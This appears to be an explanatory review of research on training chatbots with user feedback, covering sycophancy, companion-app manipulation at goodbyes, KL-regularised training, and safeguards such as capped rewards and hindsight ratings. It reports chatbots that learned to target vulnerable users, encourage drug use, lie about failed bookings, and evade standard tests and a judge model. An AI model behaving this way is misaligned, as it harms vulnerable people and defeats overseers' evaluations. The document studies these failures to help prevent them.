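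Targeting requires some way to recognize vulnerable users. With the ratings above, encouragement gains 4 points if the user is vulnerable and loses 5 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue must be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. A profile that describes someone as gullible could easily be that informative, but a single anxious message probably isn't.

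Williams and colleagues also tested weaker clues, using equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, which makes it much easier to learn to tell them apart. The chatbot could learn to use an irrelevant detail, such as whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue. When there were no profiles and the opening messages revealed little about the user, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed after two. When the two groups' opening situations were identical, it had to rely on how the conversation developed, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. A chatbot can therefore learn who is vulnerable without a label, but it will make mistakes, and nobody knows how well this would work if vulnerable users were rare.

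### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and whether it praises a poem more if the user likes it. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained only with vulnerable users. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original model.

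These tests don't include a dependent user asking for permission to gamble, so they never present the situation in which the chatbot misbehaves. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but this behavior came from ordinary training on ratings. The bad behavior also appeared outside the training situations. A chatbot that had learned to give manipulative advice also lied about bookings, so a test with the right questions could have found a problem.

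Newer tests look for manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, money or health with a model. The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Such tests could still miss manipulation that affects only a small group, because a random sample of 500 people would include only about ten from a group that makes up 2% of users.

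Reading a chatbot's written reasoning might also help. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It reasoned that a dependent user addicted to methamphetamine needed the drug for his job, then encouraged him to take some. Its scratchpads almost always presented such advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), because the reasoning justified a conclusion that training had rewarded. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these scratchpads can't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

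### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the public tests, so a developer could have concluded the problem was solved.

The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the bookings setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot then learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to book. The judge's input included the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding an error as deception, yet it often missed this subtler tactic.

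In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the bad examples. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained, because the ratings continued to favour that behaviour.

### How much the simulated users matter

The researchers wrote the vulnerability into their users, so the experiment shows what training does when users reward harmful answers, but not how many such people exist. Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risky action had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly.

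Simulated users may also be too agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply onward. If simulated users are also too generous in their ratings, Williams and colleagues' experiment makes manipulation look easier than it would be with real people. However, *PRISM-X* compared what users wrote, and people who write bluntly may still give generous ratings.

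Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers. This is plausible because Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs. But no one had trained a model on those ratings to see whether it would seek out the people who gave them.

The researchers also found the effect in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and got similar results when they trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations. All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. More capable models might be better at recognizing vulnerable users, but their safety habits might also be harder to train away.

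Williams and colleagues cite a related experiment with real people as support. In it, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could teach a model to mislead outside evaluators about whether its answers to factual and programming questions were correct. Those evaluators weren't asking for personal advice, so the result supports the claim about deception more than the claim about targeting. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites both papers and a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues as evidence that training on feedback, on bad examples or on conversations with biased users can produce manipulation or wider dishonesty.

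A direct replication would require training a chatbot on the reactions of real, vulnerable people and allowing it to harm them. Williams and colleagues did not attempt this, citing cost and ethics. Researchers can more safely test whether people reward answers that sway their judgment.

### How people respond to sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on this question with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum's readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to support or to criticize what they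 had done.

The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and the critical version, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
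| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who got the sycophantic version also trusted it more, by 6–9% in the first and third experiments. The effects on people's judgment were smaller when they discussed their own disputes, but still clear. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly, but a sycophantic reply swayed people about equally whether or not they believed a human had written it.

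In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The figures therefore combine the effect of support with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. They also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether anyone later apologized or used the chatbot again.

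Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides, and they found smaller effects. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people and showed no measurable loss of intellectual humility.

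In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they do suggest that some of the large differences in the earlier experiments arose because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves.

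The evidence that people prefer sycophancy is stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

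A developer who trained on ratings, choices or return visits would therefore probably reward sycophantic advice, as may have happened with GPT-4o. People in these experiments may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the support, and the results don't show that they did so because the chatbot had changed their minds. The reason for the ratings matters less for training than for judging intent, because if the same answer earns a high rating and leaves someone less willing to apologize, rewarding high ratings makes both outcomes more common.

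### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

A reward for longer conversations creates a different incentive to manipulate the user, and it is strongest when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied this moment in apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. A goodbye gives the app a clear sign that the user is about to leave.

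The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 200 times on each of six companion apps. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", although GPT-4o exchanged only four pairs of messages with the chatbot before each one. Two of the researchers classified the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness. Common tactics included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon and implying that the chatbot would suffer.

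De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then stop or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The control reply was more neutral in this experiment.

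| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a described action | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

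All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The promise of one more thing led to nearly 16 times as many messages as the ordinary farewell (the paper's "14x" is the increase). Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger contributed to the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of it. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship.

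Training on message counts would favour every manipulative reply in the table. Training on retention might discourage the needy and threatening replies, which made people want to quit, but it wouldn't obviously discourage the most effective one, the promise of one more thing. People who read that reply were no more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral one. However, they were only stating their intentions about an imagined app, and the same trick might annoy real users if it were repeated.

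These replies do not show that a product's developer trained the model on engagement. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the behavior comes from training, from developers' instructions or from something else. A model trained on fiction could have learned it from the many scenes in which a lover begs someone to stay. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as possessive may act that way without any reward for it.

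Comparing the apps doesn't show whether rewarding longer conversations causes manipulation either. Chai, which selected replies to keep users talking in its 2023 experiment, had the lowest rate of manipulation of the five apps where it occurred. Replika, which Williams and colleagues cite as another company that learns from users' feedback, was in the middle. Five apps are too few to reveal a pattern, and a company may have changed its methods since describing them. To find out, researchers would have to train the same chatbot with and without a reward for longer conversations, then compare how the two versions respond when a user says goodbye.

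## Where the comparison between contributors and models holds and where it fails

Few companies have published experiments that train the same chatbot with and without a reward for engagement. Far more research covers how people respond to points and badges, but it can help predict the effects of training only if a reward changes a chatbot in roughly the way it changes a person. Researchers' formal models of the two look alike, because in both a penalty for departing from a starting point counts against the reward.

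### The two formulas

In Anderson and colleagues' model, a user weighs the value of a badge against the squared distance between what they do and what they would prefer to do. When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the training program often maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

- π is the policy, and π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y to a particular prompt.
- π_ref is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.
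- r(y) is the reward for answer y, and E[r] is the average reward over the answers the policy writes.
- KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. It equals Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero if the two are identical.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It sets the price of moving away.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a typical part of training on human feedback. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, however, that some recent methods for tasks with checkable answers drop it to allow larger changes, while other researchers find that a well-designed penalty improves results.

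The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Once the policy is at its best, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The new probabilities come from multiplying each old one by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by the total so they add up to 1. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. This form is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory years before it was applied to language models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that many training methods only approximate the objective, so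 real models may not match the formula exactly.

The two penalties discourage different changes. The squared penalty is the same for raising an action from 1% to 3% of the total as for raising it from 50% to 52%. The KL penalty is much larger for the first change because it depends on ratios. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that under a KL penalty, a model can't learn an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. A badge, by contrast, can get people to do something they have never done, such as edit a tag wiki. But language models give almost every answer some tiny probability, so in practice the KL penalty makes new behavior harder to learn, not impossible.

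The KL penalty is small when training exaggerates habits the reference model already has. Suppose training makes 60% of answers flattering. The KL divergence is about 0.4 if 20% of the reference model's answers were flattering, but about 3.5 if only 0.1% were. *ARMOR* (2026) found this weakness in experiments that varied β. A model could collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the reference model already contained them. Since assistants flatter people before anyone trains them on hearts, the penalty is weak protection against sycophancy.

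| | Badge seeker | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Preferred mix of actions, p | Reference policy, π_ref |
| Reward | Value of the badge to the user, V | Score of each answer, r |
| Cost of moving away | Squared distance from p | KL divergence from π_ref, times β |
| Who sets that cost | The user's own preferences | The developer |
| Looking ahead | Essential | Not needed |
| After the reward stops | Returns to p | Stays where training left it |

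### An illustration with Meta's farewells

The farewells that Meta's chatbot learned to add show how the formula works. It multiplies the odds of a farewell by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the extra reward for an answer that contains one. In the version trained without hearts, which serves as the reference, 0.72% of answers contained "bye", so the odds were about 1 to 138. In the version trained hardest on hearts, the share was 2.8% and the odds were about 1 to 35, or about four times as high. A fourfold increase means that Δr is β·log 4, or about 1.4β.

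This illustrates the formula but does not reconstruct Meta's method. Han and colleagues also trained a version with a third as much weight on hearts. Its share of farewells was 2.0%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 1.0β. If the plain formula applied, tripling the weight would triple the advantage and raise the share to about 14%, five times what Meta measured.

The plain formula also leaves out Meta's selection of the best of four answers. However large the reward, one round of this selection can raise a rare behavior at most about fourfold, in this case from 0.72% to 2.85%. That is close to the measured 2.8%, but the match may be a coincidence because Meta repeated the selection over many rounds.

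### What remains when the reward stops

Users who voted more to earn the Electorate badge slowed down soon after they got it. A trained model has no preferred mix of behavior to return to, because training has changed the weights that determine its answers, and they stay changed when the developer switches the reward model off. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers an interpretation of the formula that fits this, in which the reference policy is a prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the updated belief. Under this interpretation, training a model is more like persuading someone than offering them a badge.

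The change can also compound. If the developer makes the trained model the next reference and keeps the same reward, the odds of a farewell rise fourfold again. The share would go from 2.8% to about 10% after a second round and 31% after a third. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that, if every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds produce the same policy as a single round with a tenth of the original β. Resetting the reference without changing β therefore weakens the penalty each time.

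Researchers disagree about whether to reset the reference. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization*, resets worked better than either a fixed β or one that shrank on the equivalent schedule. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which scores on programming-contest problems suddenly dropped, and the researchers restored stability by resetting both the reference and the optimizer, which computes each update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping sooner, because a reset weakens the constraint that preserves the model's original abilities. It describes runs in which the reward climbed steadily while scores on separate tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. None of these accounts involves hearts or thumbs-up, so it remains a prediction that farewells would compound.

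Likes may work on people more the way rewards work on a model. In Brady and colleagues' first experiment, participants' odds of choosing an outraged tweet rose by up to 10% with each trial, a rate that would quadruple the odds in about 15 trials. There was no threshold after which participants could relax, though the experiment was too short to show whether the habit would have lasted.

### One model instead of many contributors

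Most people who earn a badge barely change their behavior while working toward it. A badly chosen badge therefore distorts the work of a minority, and other contributors can still correct that work. A developer, however, updates one model that serves everybody. When OpenAI made the flattering version of GPT-4o the default in ChatGPT, there were no unaffected contributors to correct its answers.

With models, behavior varies between conversations instead of between contributors. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, misled only the simulated users who rewarded it. An average over all conversations can hide such cases, much as the average curve around a badge hid that most people were ignoring it.

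A single model is also easier to correct than a group of contributors. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. GitHub could remove its streak counters as quickly, but it couldn't return developers to the work habits they had before the counters existed.

### Rewards that nobody has to know about

The badge model applies only to users who know the rule, since someone who has never heard of a badge has no reason to depart from p. But training can change an assistant that has no information about the reward.

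*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, distinguishes a utility function, which expresses how good an outcome is, from a reward, which mechanically strengthens whatever produced it. V in the badge model is a utility, but r in the training formula need not be one for the model being trained. The essay also argues that trained models won't come to care mainly about the reward itself. That claim is separate and less settled, but farewells would become more common whether or not it is true.

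Ordinary assistant training should therefore produce nothing like the rise in effort near a badge, because each answer gets its own score and there is no count to complete. Such a pattern is still mathematically possible. Anderson and colleagues note that their user is solving a Markov decision process, the framework of states, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning is built on. If an agent could see its progress through a long task and were rewarded only at the end, training could teach it to behave differently as the end approached. The models in the experiments with hearts, thumbs and conversation length were not in that position.

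Gallus's surprise award for Wikipedia newcomers resembles training more closely than a badge does, because most newcomers couldn't have planned for it. The match is still imperfect, because the award worked on people who understood that somebody had thanked them.

### Motives outside the reward

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room. Neither the robot's reward nor the person's contract mentions a vase that later appears in their path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing fills the gap in its reward, while the person walks around it because law and custom fill the gap in the contract. Breaking the vase could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed.

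Contributors to websites have reasons to contribute besides earning badges. Jiang's simulations suggest that social motives account for most contributions to Stack Overflow, so a badge there adds only a small incentive.

Unlike the robot with the boxes, an assistant in 2026 has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people generally do walk around vases. Developers also add rewards for helpfulness and safety. Together, these partly substitute for a person's conscience and reputation. But a contributor's conscience doesn't depend on what the website scores, while a developer has to apply the rewards in the right place. At Meta, the answers to heart prompts received no helpfulness score.

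Contributors have motives of their own, which can cause problems that don't arise with a model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that economists study agents with their own desires, whereas an AI system could be given the correct reward if anyone knew how to write it down. On this view, AI misalignment arises entirely from the designer's failure to convey what they want. That is too strong, because a model also has habits from its training text. Still, a designer doesn't have to offer an assistant something it wants in exchange for accuracy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that the designer and the machine share a goal in principle, but argue that their interests conflict as soon as the stated reward differs from the intended one.

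### Thresholds in training

Training has pass marks, as badges do, but they act differently.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with an all-or-nothing reward for finished work. It argues that partial credit pulls a model toward the proxy for success, while "a fully-correct-only signal has no proxy to drift toward". That is true only if the check covers everything the developer wants. Under the KL formula, a reward of 1 for passing multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) but doesn't change the proportions among passing answers, so answers that barely pass become more common at the same rate as excellent ones.

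Setting the threshold for a reward too high fails with both people and models, but for different reasons. A person who expects never to earn a badge doesn't try for it. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and makes four attempts per prompt, will succeed on only about one prompt in 2,500, so training has almost no successes to reinforce.

Developers also use cutoffs to select training examples, as Williams and colleagues did with users' ratings. The model has no information about the cutoff, so there is no reason to expect it to speed up as it gets close.

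The people who build models do see cutoffs, at least when they decide what to launch. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release that would lower the predicted rate of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A team can keep trying new versions until one passes. If a version with no real improvement has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Research on steering may therefore apply better to AI companies' staff than to their models, though nobody seems to have studied whether teams work differently when a launch target is close. Meta's rule in *CharacterFlywheel* is to keep win rates below 65%, which is the opposite of a badge because Meta treats a very high score as a warning.

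### The case against the comparison

A skeptic could argue that the comparison is unnecessary because Meta's A/B test directly shows how hearts affect its chatbot. Badge studies would not have led researchers to expect the chatbot to say goodbye to a person typing gibberish, and the best-known finding about badges, that effort surges just before the award, would have misled them. Knowing that a fifth of badge earners shift their activity strongly toward the badge also doesn't help a developer choose how much weight to give hearts.

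The published version of this argument concerns principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on its behalf, and which includes Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of counted and uncounted work. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an online essay, concludes that the theory's findings "don't transfer easily" to the risks of advanced AI. A small change in the models' assumptions can reverse their results. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they leave out unpleasant surprises. After a long search and conversations with specialists, the researchers found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

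The essay is about catastrophes rather than chatbots that flatter, and it recommends building new models for AI, not dismissing the theory. But the charge of brittleness applies here too, and the same literature can support opposite conclusions. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used that literature to argue against a fear about AI, because the losses he saw in ordinary agency problems didn't fit the predicted disaster. He also rejected the complaint about assumptions, replying under the essay that one could make it against any theory in any field.

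### The case for it

The best argument for the comparison is that people used it before the failures happened. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask model's lesson to AI, advising designers to weaken or drop some rewards for easily measured outcomes. They also warned that optimizing for clicks might damage a social network's long-term engagement. Chai's later results on conversation length and retention fit that warning, as does OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode. But the warning didn't rest on economics alone, since the paper also cites Facebook's experience with its news feed.

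Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to turn the multitask model into a forecasting tool. They assume that a model has limited effort to divide among several qualities of an answer, and that the reward measures only some of them. Each quality gets a distortion index:

- D = λ·(r/w) + (1 − λ) if the reward measures it
- D = 1 − λ if it doesn't

w is how much the developer values the quality, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is how much the reward, rather than the developer's aims, drives the model's behavior. The table uses invented weights, with λ at 0.5 and quality growing with the square root of effort.

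| Quality | w | r | D | Ideal share of effort | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66% | 53% |
| User's satisfaction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 11% | 42% |
| User's long-term interests | 0.3 | not measured | 0.5 | 24% | 6% |

The model predicts sycophancy, and a developer could calculate the index before launch by measuring how a reward model responds to each quality. Employers can't do the same for workers, because they can't inspect workers' motives.

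Wang and Huang say that an index above 1 means a quality gets too much effort, but total effort is fixed, so the index matters only in comparison with those of other qualities. A quality with an index of 1.1 will lose effort if another's is 10. It's also unclear what "effort" means for a chatbot that can be accurate and polite in the same sentence. Sycophancy was well known by 2026, so explaining it doesn't test the theory.

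In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) ask whether the failures of proxies in economics, ecology and machine learning are only superficially alike, and propose one mechanism for all of them. Whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, pressure builds that tends to make the proxy worse. Selection needs no foresight, so this account avoids the question of effort and applies to a model with no knowledge of its reward as well as to a person counting votes. The account is too general to predict how quickly a proxy will fail, and John, Caldwell and colleagues stress that the failure is often only partial.

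*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) suggests a way to apply the economics of incentives to a model without treating it as a person. A designer chooses the reward, as an employer sets a bonus, but the agent is a language model whose response depends on a regularization term instead of a human's effort and desires. Work like this could replace the parts of the comparison that fail, such as the assumption that the model plans ahead, while keeping the problem of rewarding what is easy to count.

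The comparison is therefore more reliable about which faults to look for than about how large they will be. The human studies gave good reason to check whether raters reward flattery and whether unmeasured qualities suffer, and both checks take little effort compared with the harm a bad launch can do. Wang and Huang go beyond what developers already know with one prediction, that a model given more tools should get worse at whatever nobody evaluates. They reason that the possible interactions between tools grow much faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs with 10 tools to 190 with 20. They leave the experiment to future work.

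## Ways to use user feedback without training models to chase it

Users know best what they were trying to do, so a developer who ignores their reactions because it expects raters to reward flattery loses useful reports. Websites and AI companies have instead limited how much user feedback counts, used it for something other than a reward, or looked for a better signal. Much of the evidence on these safeguards comes from simulations and social media, and little from assistants in everyday use.

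### Caps and small weights

Stack Overflow's cap of 200 points a day limits what anyone can gain from a burst of votes. If a voting ring gives a member 50 upvotes in one day, the member earns 200 points instead of 500. If the ring spreads the same votes over three days, the member earns all 500. The cap slows cheating and weakens the incentive to chase one hugely popular post, but it doesn't make the votes more accurate. This argument for the cap is based on arithmetic, not an experiment.

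A developer can cap a reward in the same way. In the earlier example of a first novel, the candid answer scored 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the main reward, but its predicted thumbs-up score was only 0.3, against 0.7 for the flattering answer. It therefore lost once the weight on thumbs-up passed 0.75. If the thumbs-up score is capped at 0.5, the candid answer loses only when the weight passes 0.3 / 0.2, or 1.5. A cap of 0.3 would remove the flattering answer's advantage, but an answer that users love could then get the same thumbs-up score as one they merely tolerate.

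A small weight shrinks every score difference proportionally, so whether a weight is small enough depends on how widely the scores vary. If two answers to the same prompt typically differ by 0.5 on predicted thumbs but only 0.05 on quality, a thumbs weight of 0.1 gives the two signals equal influence. Han and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 on hearts nearly tripled the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot.

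### Meta's limit on win rates

Meta set its 65% limit on each release's win rate over the previous version after version 12 of its character chatbot scored well with the reward model but did not please users. *CharacterFlywheel* calls a 60% win rate ideal. The reward model learned from replies like those of earlier versions, so its scores become less reliable as a new version's replies differ more from those.

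Engagement recovered in versions 13 to 15, which the paper attributes to the limit. The paper says all three versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 exceeded it on public conversations, and elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%. A gap between win rates on public and internal conversations may be a better warning. Version 12's win rate was 27 points higher on public conversations than on internal ones, compared with 11 points for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Nobody can say where the danger begins, because there is only one clear failure to learn from.

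A limit on each release doesn't limit the total change. If five releases in a row each beat the last 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the fifth would beat the starting version 88% of the time. Meta reduces this risk by collecting new choices from annotators between releases, because a reward model quickly becomes outdated. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 matched annotators' choices on 62% of comparisons in a batch from late December. A model whose training included that batch matched 74%.

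The limit also protects Meta's own goal of engagement. A chatbot could stay below 60% at every release while getting steadily better at keeping people talking.

### Ranking examples and blocking launches

Meta now uses predicted reactions to rank possible training examples rather than as a direct reward. For each prompt, a model writes several replies and the scoring models rank them. The best reply becomes an example to imitate if its score is high enough.

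This limits how much damage a bad score can do. If a developer trains a model to imitate the best of k replies, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most

log k − (k − 1)/k.

That ceiling is 0.64 for four replies and only 3.6 for a hundred but, like the KL penalty, it gives little protection against a habit that is already common. If 20% of replies are flattering and the scoring model always scores flattering replies highest, the reply it picks from four will be flattering 59% of the time. Meta supports the change with one failed release and a list of biases, and has not published a direct comparison of the two methods.

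A company can use reactions even more sparingly, as a veto. It might refuse to launch any version that gets more thumbs-down than the current one, but give no credit for extra thumbs-up. It can then choose among the versions that pass using another measure, such as accuracy.

Using an A/B test to pick the most engaging version still optimizes for engagement, even if the training reward includes no user signal. Meta chose between two training algorithms this way and adopted the one that raised breadth by 1.52%. If the changes in breadth across the eight public versions compounded, version 15's breadth would be about 21% higher than version 7's.

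Reactions can also help staff find faults. A biased sample of complaints does less harm here than it would as a reward, because a complaint only has to lead someone to a conversation worth reading. Staff still need a more trustworthy way to check whether a fix has worked. In one of Meta's experiments, individual annotators' judgments were good enough to train a preference model but too noisy to show that it had improved. Three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained the model on all the judgments, including conflicting ones. Tested against single annotators' choices, it was right 59% of the time both before and after training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

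### Rating advice after the outcome

When someone rates advice on which television to buy right after reading it, their rating partly reflects how well they expect the television to suit them, and the assistant's answer is one reason for that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the user has seen the outcome. Raising the user's hopes then no longer helps the assistant if the television doesn't suit them.

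Real outcomes can take a long time to appear, and acting on bad advice can hurt people, so the researchers simulate the outcomes. A language model plays a shopper who wants, for example, an 8K screen. The shopper talks to the chatbot, then chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The shopper learns whether the product meets the requirement before comparing this conversation with another. The simulated outcome must not depend on the chatbot's claims, so that even if the simulator is wrong about televisions, the chatbot can't exploit the error by lying to the shopper.

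The researchers also measure how useful the advice really was:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when a suitable option costs $400 scores 0.8.

Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction but pushed usefulness below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot said that two products had 8K screens when neither did. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both satisfaction and usefulness.

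Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots at first, so an A/B test that counted thumbs-up would probably have missed the difference.

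In the experiment, people were better off with the second chatbot, but simulated shoppers supplied the training ratings for both. The participants chose from a few set questions and read answers prepared in advance. Shopping suits the method because a buyer can check the screen when the television arrives. Someone who leaves a job may not know for years whether it was a good idea, and a simulator may not predict the outcome any better than they can.

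Outcomes can also be misleading. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users who took a risky action had a good experience, so a later rating could still reward bad advice. Hindsight also doesn't help if the user never discovers that a belief is false.

### Reading what users write next

A developer who can't simulate outcomes can still read users' next messages, which contain more information than a click but need interpretation. In the sample that Peng and colleagues studied, most follow-up messages contained no explicit verdict on the previous answer. About 86% of these neutral messages were unrelated requests, and the other 14% were relevant follow-up questions.

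Peng and colleagues treated relevant follow-ups as mild approval, because they suggest the user is engaged. That may be right on average, but people also ask follow-up questions when an answer confuses them. Training on this label could once again reward models for longer conversations.

The researchers also relabeled some neutral messages as positive if the user had praised a nearby answer on the same topic. This added about 12,310 examples, and a check of 20 supported the assumption in 90% of cases. The smaller reward model preferred proper refusals 90% of the time with these examples and 68% without them. But the examples also give an answer credit for the user's mood, one of the biases that worried Meta.

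### What people say they want

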